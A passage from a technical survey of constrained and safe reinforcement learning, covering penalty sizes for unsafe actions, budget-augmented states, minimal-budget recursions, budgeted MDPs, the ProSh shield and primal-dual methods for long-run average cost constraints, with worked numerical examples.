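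A delay between an unsafe action and the resulting violation also raises the penalty needed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers deterministic problems in which an unsafe action leads to a violation within at most H steps, after which the agent receives the penalty n at every step, as in Sauté. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an unsafe action is worth at most (1 − γ^H − nγ^H)/(1 − γ), while a safe action is worth at least 0. Any n above γ^(−H) − 1 therefore makes every safe action better than every unsafe one. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps and about 151 for a delay of 500.

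Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for deterministic systems in which the agent receives the penalty once, on failure. If a system that can no longer avoid failure must fail within a bounded time, every penalty above a finite threshold yields policies that are both safe and optimal among safe policies. The threshold again grows exponentially with the delay before failure. In their simulated satellite, with γ = 0.6 and a reward of at most 1 per step, one reward function required a penalty of 111. They expect the result to extend to random dynamics but have not proved it, and they leave open whether it holds when a neural network represents the value function.

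*ROSARL* (2023) instead estimates, during learning, the smallest penalty for which an optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A smaller penalty permits unsafe behaviour, and a much larger one may slow learning. Aiming for this penalty also makes sense when no policy is completely safe.

Some actor-critic algorithms use entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the policy random. Under a finite penalty, the best policy then gives every action a nonzero probability, including the unsafe ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) therefore uses a weaker guarantee, that a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each action that makes failure unavoidable below any chosen δ > 0.

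### How often an optimal policy overspends

A finite penalty does limit the probability of overspending. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that γ_c = 1, that some policy is safe from the initial state, and that the episode never ends once the agent has overspent. Let q be the probability that an optimal policy has overspent by step T, meaning that z_T < 0. From step T on, the agent then pays n at every step, a discounted total of at least nγ^T/(1 − γ). Ordinary rewards add at most 1/(1 − γ), so the policy's value satisfies

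V_n ≤ (1 − q n γ^T)/(1 − γ)

A safe policy pays no penalties and earns at least 0, so V_n ≥ 0. It follows that

q ≤ 1/(nγ^T)

With γ = 0.99 and T = 500, γ^T is about 0.0066, and keeping q below 1% requires an n of about 15,200. For T = 1,000, it requires an n of about 2.3 million. If the agent can end the episode right after exceeding the budget, it may incur the penalty only once. The bound then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and keeping q below 1% for T = 500 requires an n of about 1.5 million.

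A loose proof does not fully explain these figures. Suppose the agent chooses once, at the start, between earning nothing forever and a gamble that earns 1 per step but has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget at step 500. It prefers the gamble until n reaches almost exactly 15,200, because discounting shrinks the distant penalties.

Much smaller penalties suffice if the agent can still act safely from every state in which it has not overspent, for example because it can always stand still at no cost. An optimal policy on the augmented state remains optimal from whatever state it reaches, so the bound can be restarted every 100 steps. Over five blocks of 100 steps, the probabilities of overspending add up to at most 5/(n · 0.99^100), or about 13.7/n, so an n of about 1,370 achieves the 1% guarantee. For 1,000 steps, the required n only doubles. The exponential growth therefore comes from states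 in which the agent has not yet overspent but can no longer avoid it.

A large n does little harm to exact value iteration. With γ = 0.99 and n = 15,200, values can fall to about −1.5 million, yet value iteration starting from zero brings every value within 1 of its limit in about 1,420 sweeps, compared with 459 if rewards stay between 0 and 1. Learning from samples is harder, because rare, huge penalties make the estimates noisy. *CSPO* (2026) raises this problem for penalties on expected cost, where large coefficients can amplify the variance of the policy gradient and make the agent too cautious. Sootla and colleagues also saw more outliers in cost when they raised n to 10,000 or more.

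Tuning the penalty n does not always make the agent take exactly the risk that the problem tolerates, as an example from Massiani and colleagues shows. One action is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns a reward and leads to failure. The risk limit allows the second action 10% of the time. The optimal policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions are equally good, so every mixture of them is optimal, including the one that always fails.

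### Removing infeasible actions

The agent needs no penalty if it can choose only among feasible actions, those after which it can still meet the constraint with certainty. Castellano and colleagues find these actions by calculating the minimal budget k∗(s, a), the smallest budget with which an agent that takes a in s can still be sure of staying within its limit. An action is feasible exactly when k∗(s, a) ≤ z. In their setting, states and actions are finite and each step causes either one unit of damage or none. The minimal budget satisfies

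k∗(s, a) = max_s′ [ d(s, a, s′) + min_a′ k∗(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over all next states with positive probability, and d(s, a, s′) is 1 if damage can occur on that transition and 0 otherwise. The agent must prepare for the worst next state but can then choose the action that needs the least budget. In the Left/Right example, k∗ is 0 for Right and 1 for Left. The recursion depends only on whether a probability is zero or positive, so Left still needs a budget of 1 even if it causes damage only once in a thousand plays. The recursion therefore forbids Left at budget 0 without the tuning that the penalty required.

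The corresponding operator, obtained by replacing k∗ on the right-hand side with any guess k, is not a contraction. Without discounting, adding 7 to every entry of k adds 7 to every entry of the result, so two guesses that differ by 7 everywhere still differ by 7 after each application. For the same reason, if k∗ is a fixed point, so is k∗ + 7. In the Left/Right example, the values 7 for Right, 8 for Left and 7 for the finished episode satisfy the recursion, but an agent that used them would consider every action infeasible with a budget of 2.

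Castellano and colleagues prove that iterating the operator from k = 0 reaches k∗. The operator is monotone, meaning raising some entries of k never lowers an entry of the result. Since 0 ≤ k∗ and k∗ is a fixed point, every iterate stays at or below k∗. The iterates also never decrease, so they converge to some k_∞ ≤ k∗, which may have infinite entries where no budget is enough.

It remains to show that k∗ ≤ k_∞. Suppose that, after the first action, the agent always takes the action with the lowest k_∞. By the recursion, k_∞ never rises along the trajectory and falls by at least 1 whenever damage occurs. It cannot fall below zero, so an agent that starts at (s, a) suffers at most k_∞(s, a) units of damage. A budget of k_∞(s, a) is therefore sufficient. Since k∗(s, a) is the smallest sufficient budget, k∗ ≤ k_∞, and so the two are equal.

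If only budgets up to B matter, values above B can be capped at B + 1. Every sweep before the last then raises at least one whole-number entry, so the iteration stops after finitely many sweeps.

Other safety operators have similar difficulties. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (2024) studies deterministic systems that must never enter an unsafe region, which corresponds to a budget of zero. All but one of its operator's fixed points represent regions where the agent can stay safe forever, and its algorithm avoids the spurious one by using data known to be safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a discount to an operator that tracks the worst safety margin along a trajectory. For a fixed policy, the discount makes the fixed point unique, but this point identifies the policy's true safe set only as the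 discount factor approaches 1.

If the constraint itself discounts costs, this compromise is unnecessary. The minimal budget then satisfies k∗(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ_c max_s′ min_a′ k∗(s′, a′). The right-hand side is a γ_c-contraction when costs are bounded, so multiple fixed points arise only when γ_c = 1.

Removing the infeasible actions leaves an ordinary reward-maximization problem. The recursion guarantees that a feasible action always leads to a state with at least one feasible action. The Bellman operator on the remaining states and actions uses the original reward, without a penalty. It is a γ-contraction by the same proof as before, since that proof does not depend on which actions the maximum is taken over. Its fixed point is V_∞ on the feasible states.

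### Learning which actions are feasible

The agent must first discover which transitions can occur. Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that can draw a next state from any state and action, and a known number μ > 0 such that every possible outcome has probability at least μ. The chance of missing a particular outcome in N draws is then at most (1 − μ)^N ≤ e^(−μN). Adding this up over at most 2|S|²|A| outcomes, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, shows that

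N ≥ (1/μ) log(2|S|²|A|/δ)

draws per state-action pair reveal every possible outcome with probability at least 1 − δ. The iteration then gives k∗ exactly, because it needs no estimate of the probabilities. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, N is about 15,900, or 6.4 million draws in total.

This number does not depend on γ or on any desired accuracy. Castellano and colleagues compare it with the number of samples needed to learn an ε-optimal policy, which grows with 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). But the assumptions are demanding. The draws may miss an outcome rarer than μ, which can only make k∗ too low, so the agent may treat an infeasible action as feasible. The draws must also include dangerous actions, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. Rare damage makes both approaches harder, since the required n grows with 1/p in the Left/Right example and the required number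 of draws grows with 1/μ. In more general problems, such as those with several budgets, finding any feasible policy can also be computationally hard.

### Budget-conditioned reachability

Brahmanage and Kumar restrict actions similarly, but their constraint is a limit on expected discounted cost, and cost and reward share the discount γ. Let V_C(s) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from s, and Q_C(s, a) the lowest after taking a in s. Their method permits action a in s if Q_C(s, a) ≤ z. It learns V_C and Q_C without using the reward and needs neither a penalty nor a multiplier.

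In a deterministic problem, the agent can track its remaining budget z with the usual update, (z − c(s, a))/γ. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every policy restricted to permitted actions then meets the constraint, and that the restriction excludes no deterministic policy that meets it.

Exact tracking fails when transitions are random. Suppose the budget is 1 and there is no discounting. A zero-cost action leads with equal probability to a blocked road, where the agent cannot avoid a cost of 2, or to a clear road, where it can avoid all cost. The lowest expected cost is 1, so the method permits the action. On the blocked road, the agent has a budget of 1 but no permitted action. On the clear road, it may still incur a cost of 1, its full budget, which would raise the expected cost to 1.5.

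Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the update with

z′ = V_C(s′) + (z − Q_C(s, a))/γ

Each next state receives the minimum budget it needs plus an equal share of what is left over. In the example, the blocked road receives 2 and the clear road 0. Since Q_C(s, a) equals c(s, a) plus γ times the average of V_C(s′), the update implies c(s, a) + γE[z′] = z, so the budget balances on average. The paper proves that an agent restricted to permitted actions always has a permitted action available and that its expected future cost never exceeds z. The initial budget needs a similar adjustment for the starting state, and B must be at least the average of V_C over starting states.

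The guarantee applies to average cost, so individual trajectories can exceed the budget. In the road example, half of all trajectories have a cost of 2, although the budget is 1. The guarantee also assumes exact values of V_C and Q_C, whereas Brahmanage and Kumar estimate them from a fixed dataset in their main experiments. With these estimates, the method kept average cost within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks.

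The restriction can also exclude good policies when transitions are random. Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method in a grid world where they could compute the true optimum. It matched the optimum under deterministic movement and got slightly less reward under noisy movement. The gap can be much larger. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 and moves with equal probability to one of two states. Both states have an action with no cost and no reward, and the first also has an action with a cost of 2 and a reward of 10. Taking that action whenever the agent reaches the first state has an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 5, so it satisfies the constraint. But the update gives each state a budget of 1, which rules out the action, so the agent gets no reward.

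## Constraints on expected cost: policies that choose their next budget

In the last example, the agent should incur a cost of 2 in the first state and none in the second, but an equal split of the budget rules this out. A budget that tracks realised cost, as in Sauté RL, also rules it out. The move incurs no cost, so the agent arrives with its full budget of 1, which is too small for the rewarding action.

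Under an expectation constraint, the cost an agent may incur in one state depends on the cost it would have incurred in states it did not reach, which it cannot infer from its own realised cost. One remedy is to make dividing the budget part of the policy. Before the next state is known, the agent decides how much expected cost to allow in each possible next state.

### A budget for every next state

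The augmented state is again (s, z), but z now limits the expected discounted cost from s onwards. An augmented action is a pair (a, b), where a is an ordinary action and b(s′) is the budget that the agent will have if the next state is s′. The agent may choose (a, b) only if

c(s, a) + γ_c Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ z

The next augmented state is (s′, b(s′)), the reward is unchanged, and the Bellman equation is

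V(s, z) = max_(a,b) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b(s′)) ]

where the maximum is over permitted pairs. In the example, the agent can choose budgets of 2 and 0, since ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1, and it earns 5 on average.

Together, these one-step conditions enforce the original constraint if budgets cannot be negative. Applying the inequality k times shows that the expected discounted cost of the first k steps, plus γ_c^k times the expected budget at step k, is at most z. Since the budget term is nonnegative, the expected discounted cost of the first k steps is at most z for every k, and so is the expected total. Without a lower limit on b, the agent could violate the constraint by making the next budget negative and carrying the deficit forward forever. A tighter lower limit is V_C(s′), the lowest achievable expected cost from s′. With this limit, an agent whose budget is at least V_C(s)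 always has a permitted choice, because it can take the action that minimizes expected total cost and give each next state s′ a budget of exactly V_C(s′).

In the same construction, a policy under an almost-sure constraint doesn't need to choose its next budgets. The constraint depends on the worst next state instead of the average, so without discounting the condition becomes c(s, a) + max_s′ b(s′) ≤ z. Raising the budget of one next state doesn't lower the limit for the others, so the agent can give each of them z − c(s, a), which is the realised-cost budget.

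### Earlier versions in control theory

*Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) compares two earlier papers that apply dynamic programming to expected-cost constraints in different ways. *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control* (Chen and Blankenship, 2004) uses the construction above, in which each action includes a new cost limit for every possible next state. *Constrained Markovian decision processes* (Piunovskiy and Mao, 2000) instead replaces the state s with a probability distribution over states. An action is then a rule that gives the probability of each ordinary action in each state.

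Piunovskiy illustrates the version with distributions using a single-server queue. A customer who arrives while the server is busy is lost, at a penalty. The controller can choose intensive service for a step, at cost e, to make the server more likely to finish. If the server is busy with probability p, and the controller chooses intensive service with probability u when it is busy, the expected cost of the step is p·u·e and the next budget is (z − p·u·e)/γ_c. This is the remaining-budget update with expected cost in place of realised cost. The distribution changes deterministically, so there is only one next budget to compute, but the state becomes a point in a continuous space even when the original process has only two states. Piunovskiy considers the two methods almost equivalent computationally, with a possible slight advantage for Chen and Blankenship's.

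The queue also shows how much looser the expectation constraint is than an almost-sure one. Under an undiscounted almost-sure limit on service costs, Piunovskiy finds a single optimal policy, which uses intensive service whenever the server is busy and the budget allows it. Under the expectation constraint, where penalty and cost share a discount factor, many policies are optimal when the budget is too small for constant intensive service. The optimal value is linear in the budget over this range, so a unit of expected cost improves it by the same amount whether the controller uses that unit early or late.

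Chen and Blankenship prove that their operators are contractions, and so have unique fixed points. The short proof for ordinary MDPs also applies to the Bellman equation above. Whether a pair (a, b) is permitted depends on the costs, the transition probabilities and V_C, none of which change during value iteration. The operator therefore maximises over the same set of pairs for any two value functions, as that proof requires. For policies that do not randomise, Chen and Feinberg (2007), in *Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes*, also show that the finite-horizon value functions converge to the infinite-horizon one.

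In 2016, Craig Boutilier and Tyler Lu used the idea for a new purpose in their budgeted Markov decision processes. They looked for one policy that takes the budget as an input and is optimal for every budget in a range. The designer would not have to fix the budget before planning, and an operator could adjust the acceptable risk while the system is running. Their algorithm requires finitely many states and known transition probabilities.

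### Learning reward and cost together

In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) aimed to learn such a policy from data. For each augmented state and action, their agent learns the expected future reward, Q_r, and the expected future cost, Q_c, both discounted by γ.

Carrara and colleagues also simplify the action by having the agent choose an ordinary action and a single next budget z′, which applies whatever the next state is. This keeps the action space small but can lose reward. Suppose the second state in the opening example also offers a costly action, with a cost of 2 and a reward of only 1. With separate budgets of 2 and 0 for the two states, the agent still earns 5. With a common budget of 1, it takes the costly action half the time in either state and earns ½ · 5 + ½ · 0.5 = 2.75. Their definition of optimality limits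 only the expected cost from the starting state, which would allow a reward of 5. But their proof also assumes that the policy keeps to its budget in every later state, so the optimality theorem is safest read as a result about such policies.

For a fixed policy, Q_r and Q_c are ordinary expected sums, and Carrara and colleagues show that the policy evaluation operator is a γ-contraction whose only fixed point is (Q_r, Q_c).

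In each augmented state, the agent improves the policy by choosing the action probabilities that maximise the average of Q_r while keeping the average of Q_c within z, breaking ties in favour of lower cost. The solution can be found by plotting each action as a point, with its estimated cost on the horizontal axis and its estimated reward on the vertical axis, and drawing the upper edge of the convex hull. The best choice is where this edge meets the vertical line at z, which usually means mixing the two actions at the neighbouring corners. If the most rewarding action has an estimated cost below z, the agent takes that action.

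The optimality operator 𝒯 adds the immediate reward and cost to the discounted values of this greedy choice. Carrara and colleagues prove that the optimal pair (Q_r, Q_c) is a fixed point of 𝒯, but that 𝒯 is not a contraction in any problem with at least two actions. They also show that no constant bounds the factor by which 𝒯 can increase the distance between two estimates.

### Why small errors in cost can become large errors in reward

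The following numbers are a version of their counterexample, with γ = 0.9 and a next budget of 0.01. Two estimates of Q differ only in cost, by 0.01 for each action:

| | Reward (both estimates) | Cost, first estimate | Cost, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Go | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Under the first estimate, Go just fits the budget, so the greedy choice has a reward of 10. Under the second, Stay uses up the whole budget and any probability of choosing Go would exceed it, so the greedy choice is Stay, with a reward of 0. After discounting, the two updated estimates differ by 9, which is 900 times the original difference. A γ-contraction would have reduced the difference to at most 0.009.

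The ordinary proof maximises both value functions over the same set of actions. Here, the agent uses its current estimate of Q_c to decide which choices satisfy the constraint, so the two maximisations are over different sets. Chen and Blankenship's formulation avoids this problem because the agent checks the constraint using known costs and budgets it sets itself.

Randomisation reduces the effect but does not remove it. If the costs in the second estimate had been 0.005 and 0.015, the agent could have chosen each action with probability 1/2 and kept a reward of 5. The jump is large because Go adds 10 units of reward for only 0.01 units of cost. An agent that cannot randomise is worse off, because any increase in the estimated cost of Go above 0.01 would cut its reward from 10 to 0.

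### The conjecture about smooth value functions

Carrara and colleagues conjecture that 𝒯 is a contraction on a smaller class of functions, those for which the estimated rewards of two actions differ by at most L times the difference in their estimated costs, where L < 1/γ − 1. Their proof sketch gives a contraction factor of γ(1 + L), which is below 1 under this condition. The condition is demanding, since two actions whose expected costs differ by one unit may differ in reward by at most 0.11 units when γ = 0.9, and by at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99. In the Left/Right example, a one-unit difference in cost comes with a one-unit difference in reward.

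The conjecture also fails as stated. Suppose γ = 0.9, the budget is 2, and there are two actions, Safe and Risky. Safe has an estimated reward of 1 and a cost of 0. Risky has a cost of 1, and its estimated reward is 0.99 in one estimate and 1.01 in another. Both estimates belong to the class, since a cost difference of 1 comes with a reward difference of only 0.01. Both actions fit within the budget, so the agent takes the one with the higher estimated reward, which is Safe under the first estimate and Risky under the second. The estimates differ by 0.02, but after the update their costs differ by 0.9. The sketch covers greedy choices that use up the whole budget. This example falls under the remaining case, which Carrara and colleagues note should also be considered.

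An iteration can converge without being a contraction, as Castellano and colleagues' calculation of the minimal budget does. Carrara and colleagues report that their iteration reached a fixed point in their experiments, which included a simulated dialogue system and simulated driving on a two-lane road. Convergence is certain if every episode ends after H steps and the state includes the time. The values at each step then depend only on those at the next, so H sweeps are enough to determine them all, however much 𝒯 magnifies errors. For problems without a fixed end, Carrara and colleagues do not prove convergence, and the later methods described below leave the question open because they replace 𝒯 with other updates.

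The estimates can also be wrong at a fixed point. In the driving task, the agent incurred a cost for each step in the oncoming lane. With a budget of 0, its average cost was about 0.1. Carrara and colleagues attribute the underestimated cost to learning from samples and to the neural network.

### Dividing the budget is a knapsack problem

Giving each next state its own budget restores the contraction, but every update then includes an optimisation over all possible divisions. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, shows how hard this is for deterministic policies. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of three states. Each offers a free action without reward and a costly one:

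| Next state | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |

The agent has an expected budget of 7/3 and there is no discounting, so the three budgets can total at most 7. State 3 offers the most reward per unit of cost, but giving it the budget it needs leaves too little for state 1 or state 2, and the total reward is 7. Giving states 1 and 2 the budgets they need yields 9. Choosing which states get a budget is a knapsack problem, in which one picks the best set of items under a weight limit. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. With 40 next states, there are about a trillion sets to compare.

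A policy that may randomise has an easier task because it can include part of an item, so filling the budget in order of reward per unit of cost is optimal. In the example, it always takes the costly action in state 3 and spends the remaining 2 units by taking the costly action in state 1 with probability 2/3, for a total of about 9.67. Boutilier and Lu's algorithm sorts the next states by a similar ratio, which Carrara and colleagues point out is impossible when the next states form a continuum. Linear programming also finds optimal randomised policies under expectation constraints in polynomial time. The hardness therefore applies to deterministic policies, which a designer may prefer because they behave predictably, and to other types of constraint.

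McMahan's algorithm approximates each update in the way that computer scientists approximate the knapsack problem. It goes through the next states one at a time, chooses a budget for each, and keeps track of the expected cost committed so far. Many different totals can arise, so the algorithm rounds each one up to a multiple of a small unit ℓ. Rounding up could make a permitted division look too expensive, so the algorithm also raises the limit slightly, by ℓ(|S| + 1), where |S| is the number of states. It rounds the budgets in the augmented state in the same way. The errors add up over the states within each update and over the H steps of an episode, which is why McMahan sets

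ℓ = ε / (1 + (|S| + 1)H)

The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best deterministic policy that keeps to the budget, and it exceeds the budget by at most ε. If no policy can meet the constraint, the algorithm may report this instead. The guarantee requires costs of moderate size, and McMahan shows that it is essentially the best possible unless P = NP. It extends to chance, almost-sure and anytime constraints, and to any fixed number of constraints of different types. McMahan's earlier *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) handles only one constraint. It reverses the roles of reward and cost, so the augmented state holds the reward that the agent still has to earn, and each update minimises cost.

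The algorithm runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. For a single constraint, the bound on its running time grows with H⁷|S|⁶ and with the cube of 1/ε. With ten states, ten steps, two actions and an ε of one tenth of the range of costs, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm is a planning method, so it needs the transition probabilities. It works backwards from the last step, so its guarantee does not rely on a contraction.

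### ProSh: a shield based on a learned cost critic

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents an algorithm for agents that do not know the transition probabilities. It combines a budget in the state with a shield, a filter that corrects the policy's choices before the agent acts. The shield uses a cost critic Q_b(s, a), which estimates the lowest expected cost after taking a in s. This lowest cost does not depend on the reward or on the policy the agent is learning, and it is the fixed point of an ordinary Bellman operator with a minimum in place of the maximum. The operator is therefore a γ_c-contraction. ProSh thus avoids the circularity in Carrara and colleagues' operator, where estimates of the current policy's cost determine the policy.

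In each augmented state (s, z), the policy proposes a probability p_a for each action and a budget y_a that goes with it. The shield first raises any y_a that is below Q_b(s, a). It then checks whether the average budget t = Σ_a p_a y_a is within z. If it is not, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, q = min_a Q_b(s, a), with probability

λ = (t − z)/(t − q)

which brings the average budget down to exactly z. If z is already below q, the agent takes the cheapest action with certainty.

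Suppose the budget is 0.5, one action has cost 1 and reward 1, and the other has cost 0 and reward 0. A policy that always proposes the costly action has t = 1 and q = 0, so λ = 0.5, and the shielded policy takes each action half the time, which is optimal under the expectation constraint. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar example to show that a conventional shield would block the costly action, and that Sauté would reject any trajectory that includes it.

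After the agent has taken action a with budget y_a, its next budget is

z′ = Q_b(s′) + (y_a − Q_b(s, a))/γ_c

where Q_b(s′) is the lowest value of Q_b in s′. This is Brahmanage and Kumar's rule with y_a in place of z, so the policy chooses how to divide its budget between actions but not between the states that may follow one action. In the opening example, both states still receive a budget of 1. The agent can now take the costly action half the time in the first state, so it earns 2.5, compared with 0 under Brahmanage and Kumar's method and 5 at the optimum.

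### What ProSh guarantees

The conference version, *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026), states the safety bound in its simplest form. Let Δ be the largest error of Q_b over all states and actions. If the initial budget z_0 is at least the estimated minimum cost, every shielded policy satisfies

expected cost ≤ z_0 + 2Δ/(1 − γ_c)

The bound follows from the budget update. In each step, the agent gives up an average budget of Q_b(s, a) minus γ_c times the expected value of Q_b(s′). With a perfect critic, this equals the cost c(s, a). If each Q_b value is off by up to Δ, it can fall short of the cost by up to (1 + γ_c)Δ, which is less than 2Δ. The discounted sum of these shortfalls over all steps gives the bound.

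The factor 1/(1 − γ_c) makes the guarantee sensitive to small errors. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2, and an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10. The actual excess depends on the pattern of the errors and is largest when they differ between a state and its successors. If the critic instead underestimates every cost by the same amount δ, the two errors in each step nearly cancel, and the total excess is at most δ.

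The bound holds throughout training for the current value of Δ, but Δ is likely to be largest at the beginning, when the critic has seen little data. Δ also covers every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list settings in which Δ tends to zero, such as tabular Q-learning with enough exploration and, under restrictive assumptions, very wide neural networks. However, tabular Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying costly actions, which the shield makes rare. An agent can start with a budget below B to leave a margin for critic error, but choosing the margin requires some idea of Δ.

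The guarantee on reward is weaker and covers only deterministic environments. In these environments, some shielded policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget B, and its expected cost is at most B + 4Δ/(1 − γ_c). Hamel-de le Court and colleagues call the algorithm asymptotically optimal on this basis, but the theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the underlying actor-critic method. For stochastic environments, they suggest learning another function to guide how the agent divides its budget among the next states.

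Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and cost limits of 5 or 10 per episode. ProSh stayed within the limit throughout training on the two running tasks and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. On the two navigation tasks, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across seeds extended above it. A version of Sauté was the only other method that was consistently safe. That version earned the most reward on one running task, but it earned less than ProSh on the other five tasks and very little on the navigation tasks. Some of that gap is expected because Sauté aims to keep every trajectory within the budget, while ProSh aims to keep only the average cost within it.

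## Constraints on long-run averages: multipliers and accumulated violation as state

ProSh and the methods before it limit a discounted cost or the cost of an episode that ends. Some tasks never end, such as running a radio transmitter that must keep its average power use within a limit. For these tasks, a limit on discounted cost is a poor substitute for a limit on long-run average cost. With γ_c = 0.9, a policy that incurs no cost for 100 steps and a cost of 1 at every later step has a discounted cost below 0.0003, but its long-run average cost is 1.

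Let J_r(π) and J_c(π) be the long-run average reward and cost per step under policy π, and let B now be the limit on average cost per step. The agent should maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ B. Any finite excess cost vanishes from the long-run average, so an initial budget has no meaning here. Researchers have instead added two other variables to the state, the Lagrange multiplier for the cost constraint and the running total of cost in excess of B per step.

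### Adjusting the price of cost

The primal-dual method attaches a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, to each unit of cost and works with the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − B)

It alternates between two steps. The primal step improves the policy for the priced reward r − λ(c − B), which involves no explicit constraint. The dual step raises the price if the agent has overspent and lowers it otherwise:

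λ ← max(0, λ + η (observed average cost − B))

where η is a step size. For a fixed λ, the primal step has an ordinary average-reward Bellman equation:

ρ + h(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) − λ(c(s, a) − B) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

Here ρ is the best average penalized reward, and h(s) measures how much starting in s adds to the total penalized reward, relative to other starting states. Without a discount, the operator on the right-hand side is not a contraction in the sup norm, so guaranteeing that value iteration converges requires conditions on how the states connect.

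Let d(λ) be the maximum of L(π, λ) over policies, and P∗ the best average reward under the constraint. Every policy that satisfies the constraint has L(π, λ) ≥ J_r(π), so d(λ) ≥ P∗ for every multiplier λ. Strong duality, which holds for these problems under mild conditions, means that the minimum of d equals P∗. Some multiplier λ∗ therefore gives d(λ∗) = P∗, but a policy that maximizes L(π, λ∗) may still violate the constraint.

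Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show this with an example of three locations, R0, R1 and R2, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021; journal version 2024). From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It earns 1 for each step in R0 but must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and a third in R2. Equivalently, each step outside R1 adds 1 to one cost, each step outside R2 adds 1 to another, and each cost may average at most 2/3 per step. An optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every location, and so spends a third of its time in each.

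With multipliers λ_1 and λ_2, the Lagrangian reward is, up to a constant, 1 in R0, λ_1 in R1 and λ_2 in R2. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent does best to return to R0 every second step, so it spends only half its time in R1 and R2 instead of the required two thirds. If either multiplier is above 1, it does best to stay in the region with the larger multiplier. If one multiplier is 1 and the other is lower, it avoids the region with the lower multiplier. If both are 1, every location gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the many that violate the constraint.

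Such ties are common, and they must occur at λ∗ whenever the constrained optimum needs randomisation, because the priced problem also has a deterministic optimal policy. In the Left/Right example under an expectation constraint, the priced reward of Left is 1 − λ. At λ = 1, the policy with p = 2/3 and the policy that always plays Right are both optimal.

### Keeping the price moving after training

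Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier λ to the state. During training, the agent learns a policy π(s, λ) that maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, for each λ in a range. Because λ is held fixed in each of these problems, they are ordinary reinforcement learning problems, and the agent can use any standard algorithm. During execution, the agent stops learning and follows π(s, λ_k) for an epoch of T_0 steps. It then compares its average cost with B, updates the multiplier to λ_{k+1} and starts the next epoch.

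If the multiplier starts at zero and the truncation at zero never applies, λ_k equals η/T_0 times the total excess cost so far. The multiplier therefore records past excess cost, which the location alone does not. In the monitoring example, repeating the sequence R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2 is optimal and requires no randomisation, but an agent that sees only its location cannot follow it.

In their run of the example, with T_0 = 10 and η = 0.5, the policy in R1 switched between never staying and always staying. Either choice would violate the constraints if the agent kept to it, but over all epochs the agent spent an average of one third of its time in R1. A classical primal-dual method produced similar switching with a long delay, because it had to relearn the policy after each change in the multiplier. The multiplier for R1 passed 1 at about iteration 382,000, but the policy did not change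 until about iteration 390,000.

### What the theorem guarantees

Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Some policy keeps every average cost below its allowance by a margin κ > 0. This is the Slater condition.
- The difference between cost and allowance at any step is at most M in absolute value.
- The policy followed at λ_k exactly maximises L(π, λ_k).
- The average cost observed in an epoch equals, in expectation, the long-run average cost of the policy followed in it.

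With probability one, the trajectory's long-run average cost is then at most B. Its expected long-run average reward is at least P∗ − ηM²/2. With m constraints, M must bound the length of the whole vector of excess costs. If M instead bounds each excess cost separately, the reward loss ηM²/2 should be multiplied by m, a factor missing from the printed theorem.

The argument for feasibility starts from the price update. Since truncation at zero can only raise λ, adding up K updates gives

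average excess cost over K epochs ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK)

The excess therefore disappears in the long run if the multiplier stays bounded, which the margin κ ensures. A policy π† with this margin gives d(λ) ≥ J_r(π†) + κλ, so d grows at least linearly with λ. Whenever d(λ_k) exceeds P∗ by more than ηM²/2, the update moves the multiplier closer to λ∗ on average.

The theorem gives little protection early on and does not guarantee safety in a single short episode. Starting from λ_0 = 0, the inequality allows a total excess of up to T_0λ_K/η. Halving η halves the bound on lost reward but doubles the allowed excess. In the monitoring run, the agent had to fall 20 steps behind in a region before that region's multiplier reached 1.

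In a larger experiment, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues required an agent in a square to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But each epoch lasted one step, and the cost of a single step depends heavily on where the agent is, so the fourth assumption is unlikely to hold. A second theorem replaces that assumption with sufficiently long epochs and a growth condition on d, but with a further loss in reward.

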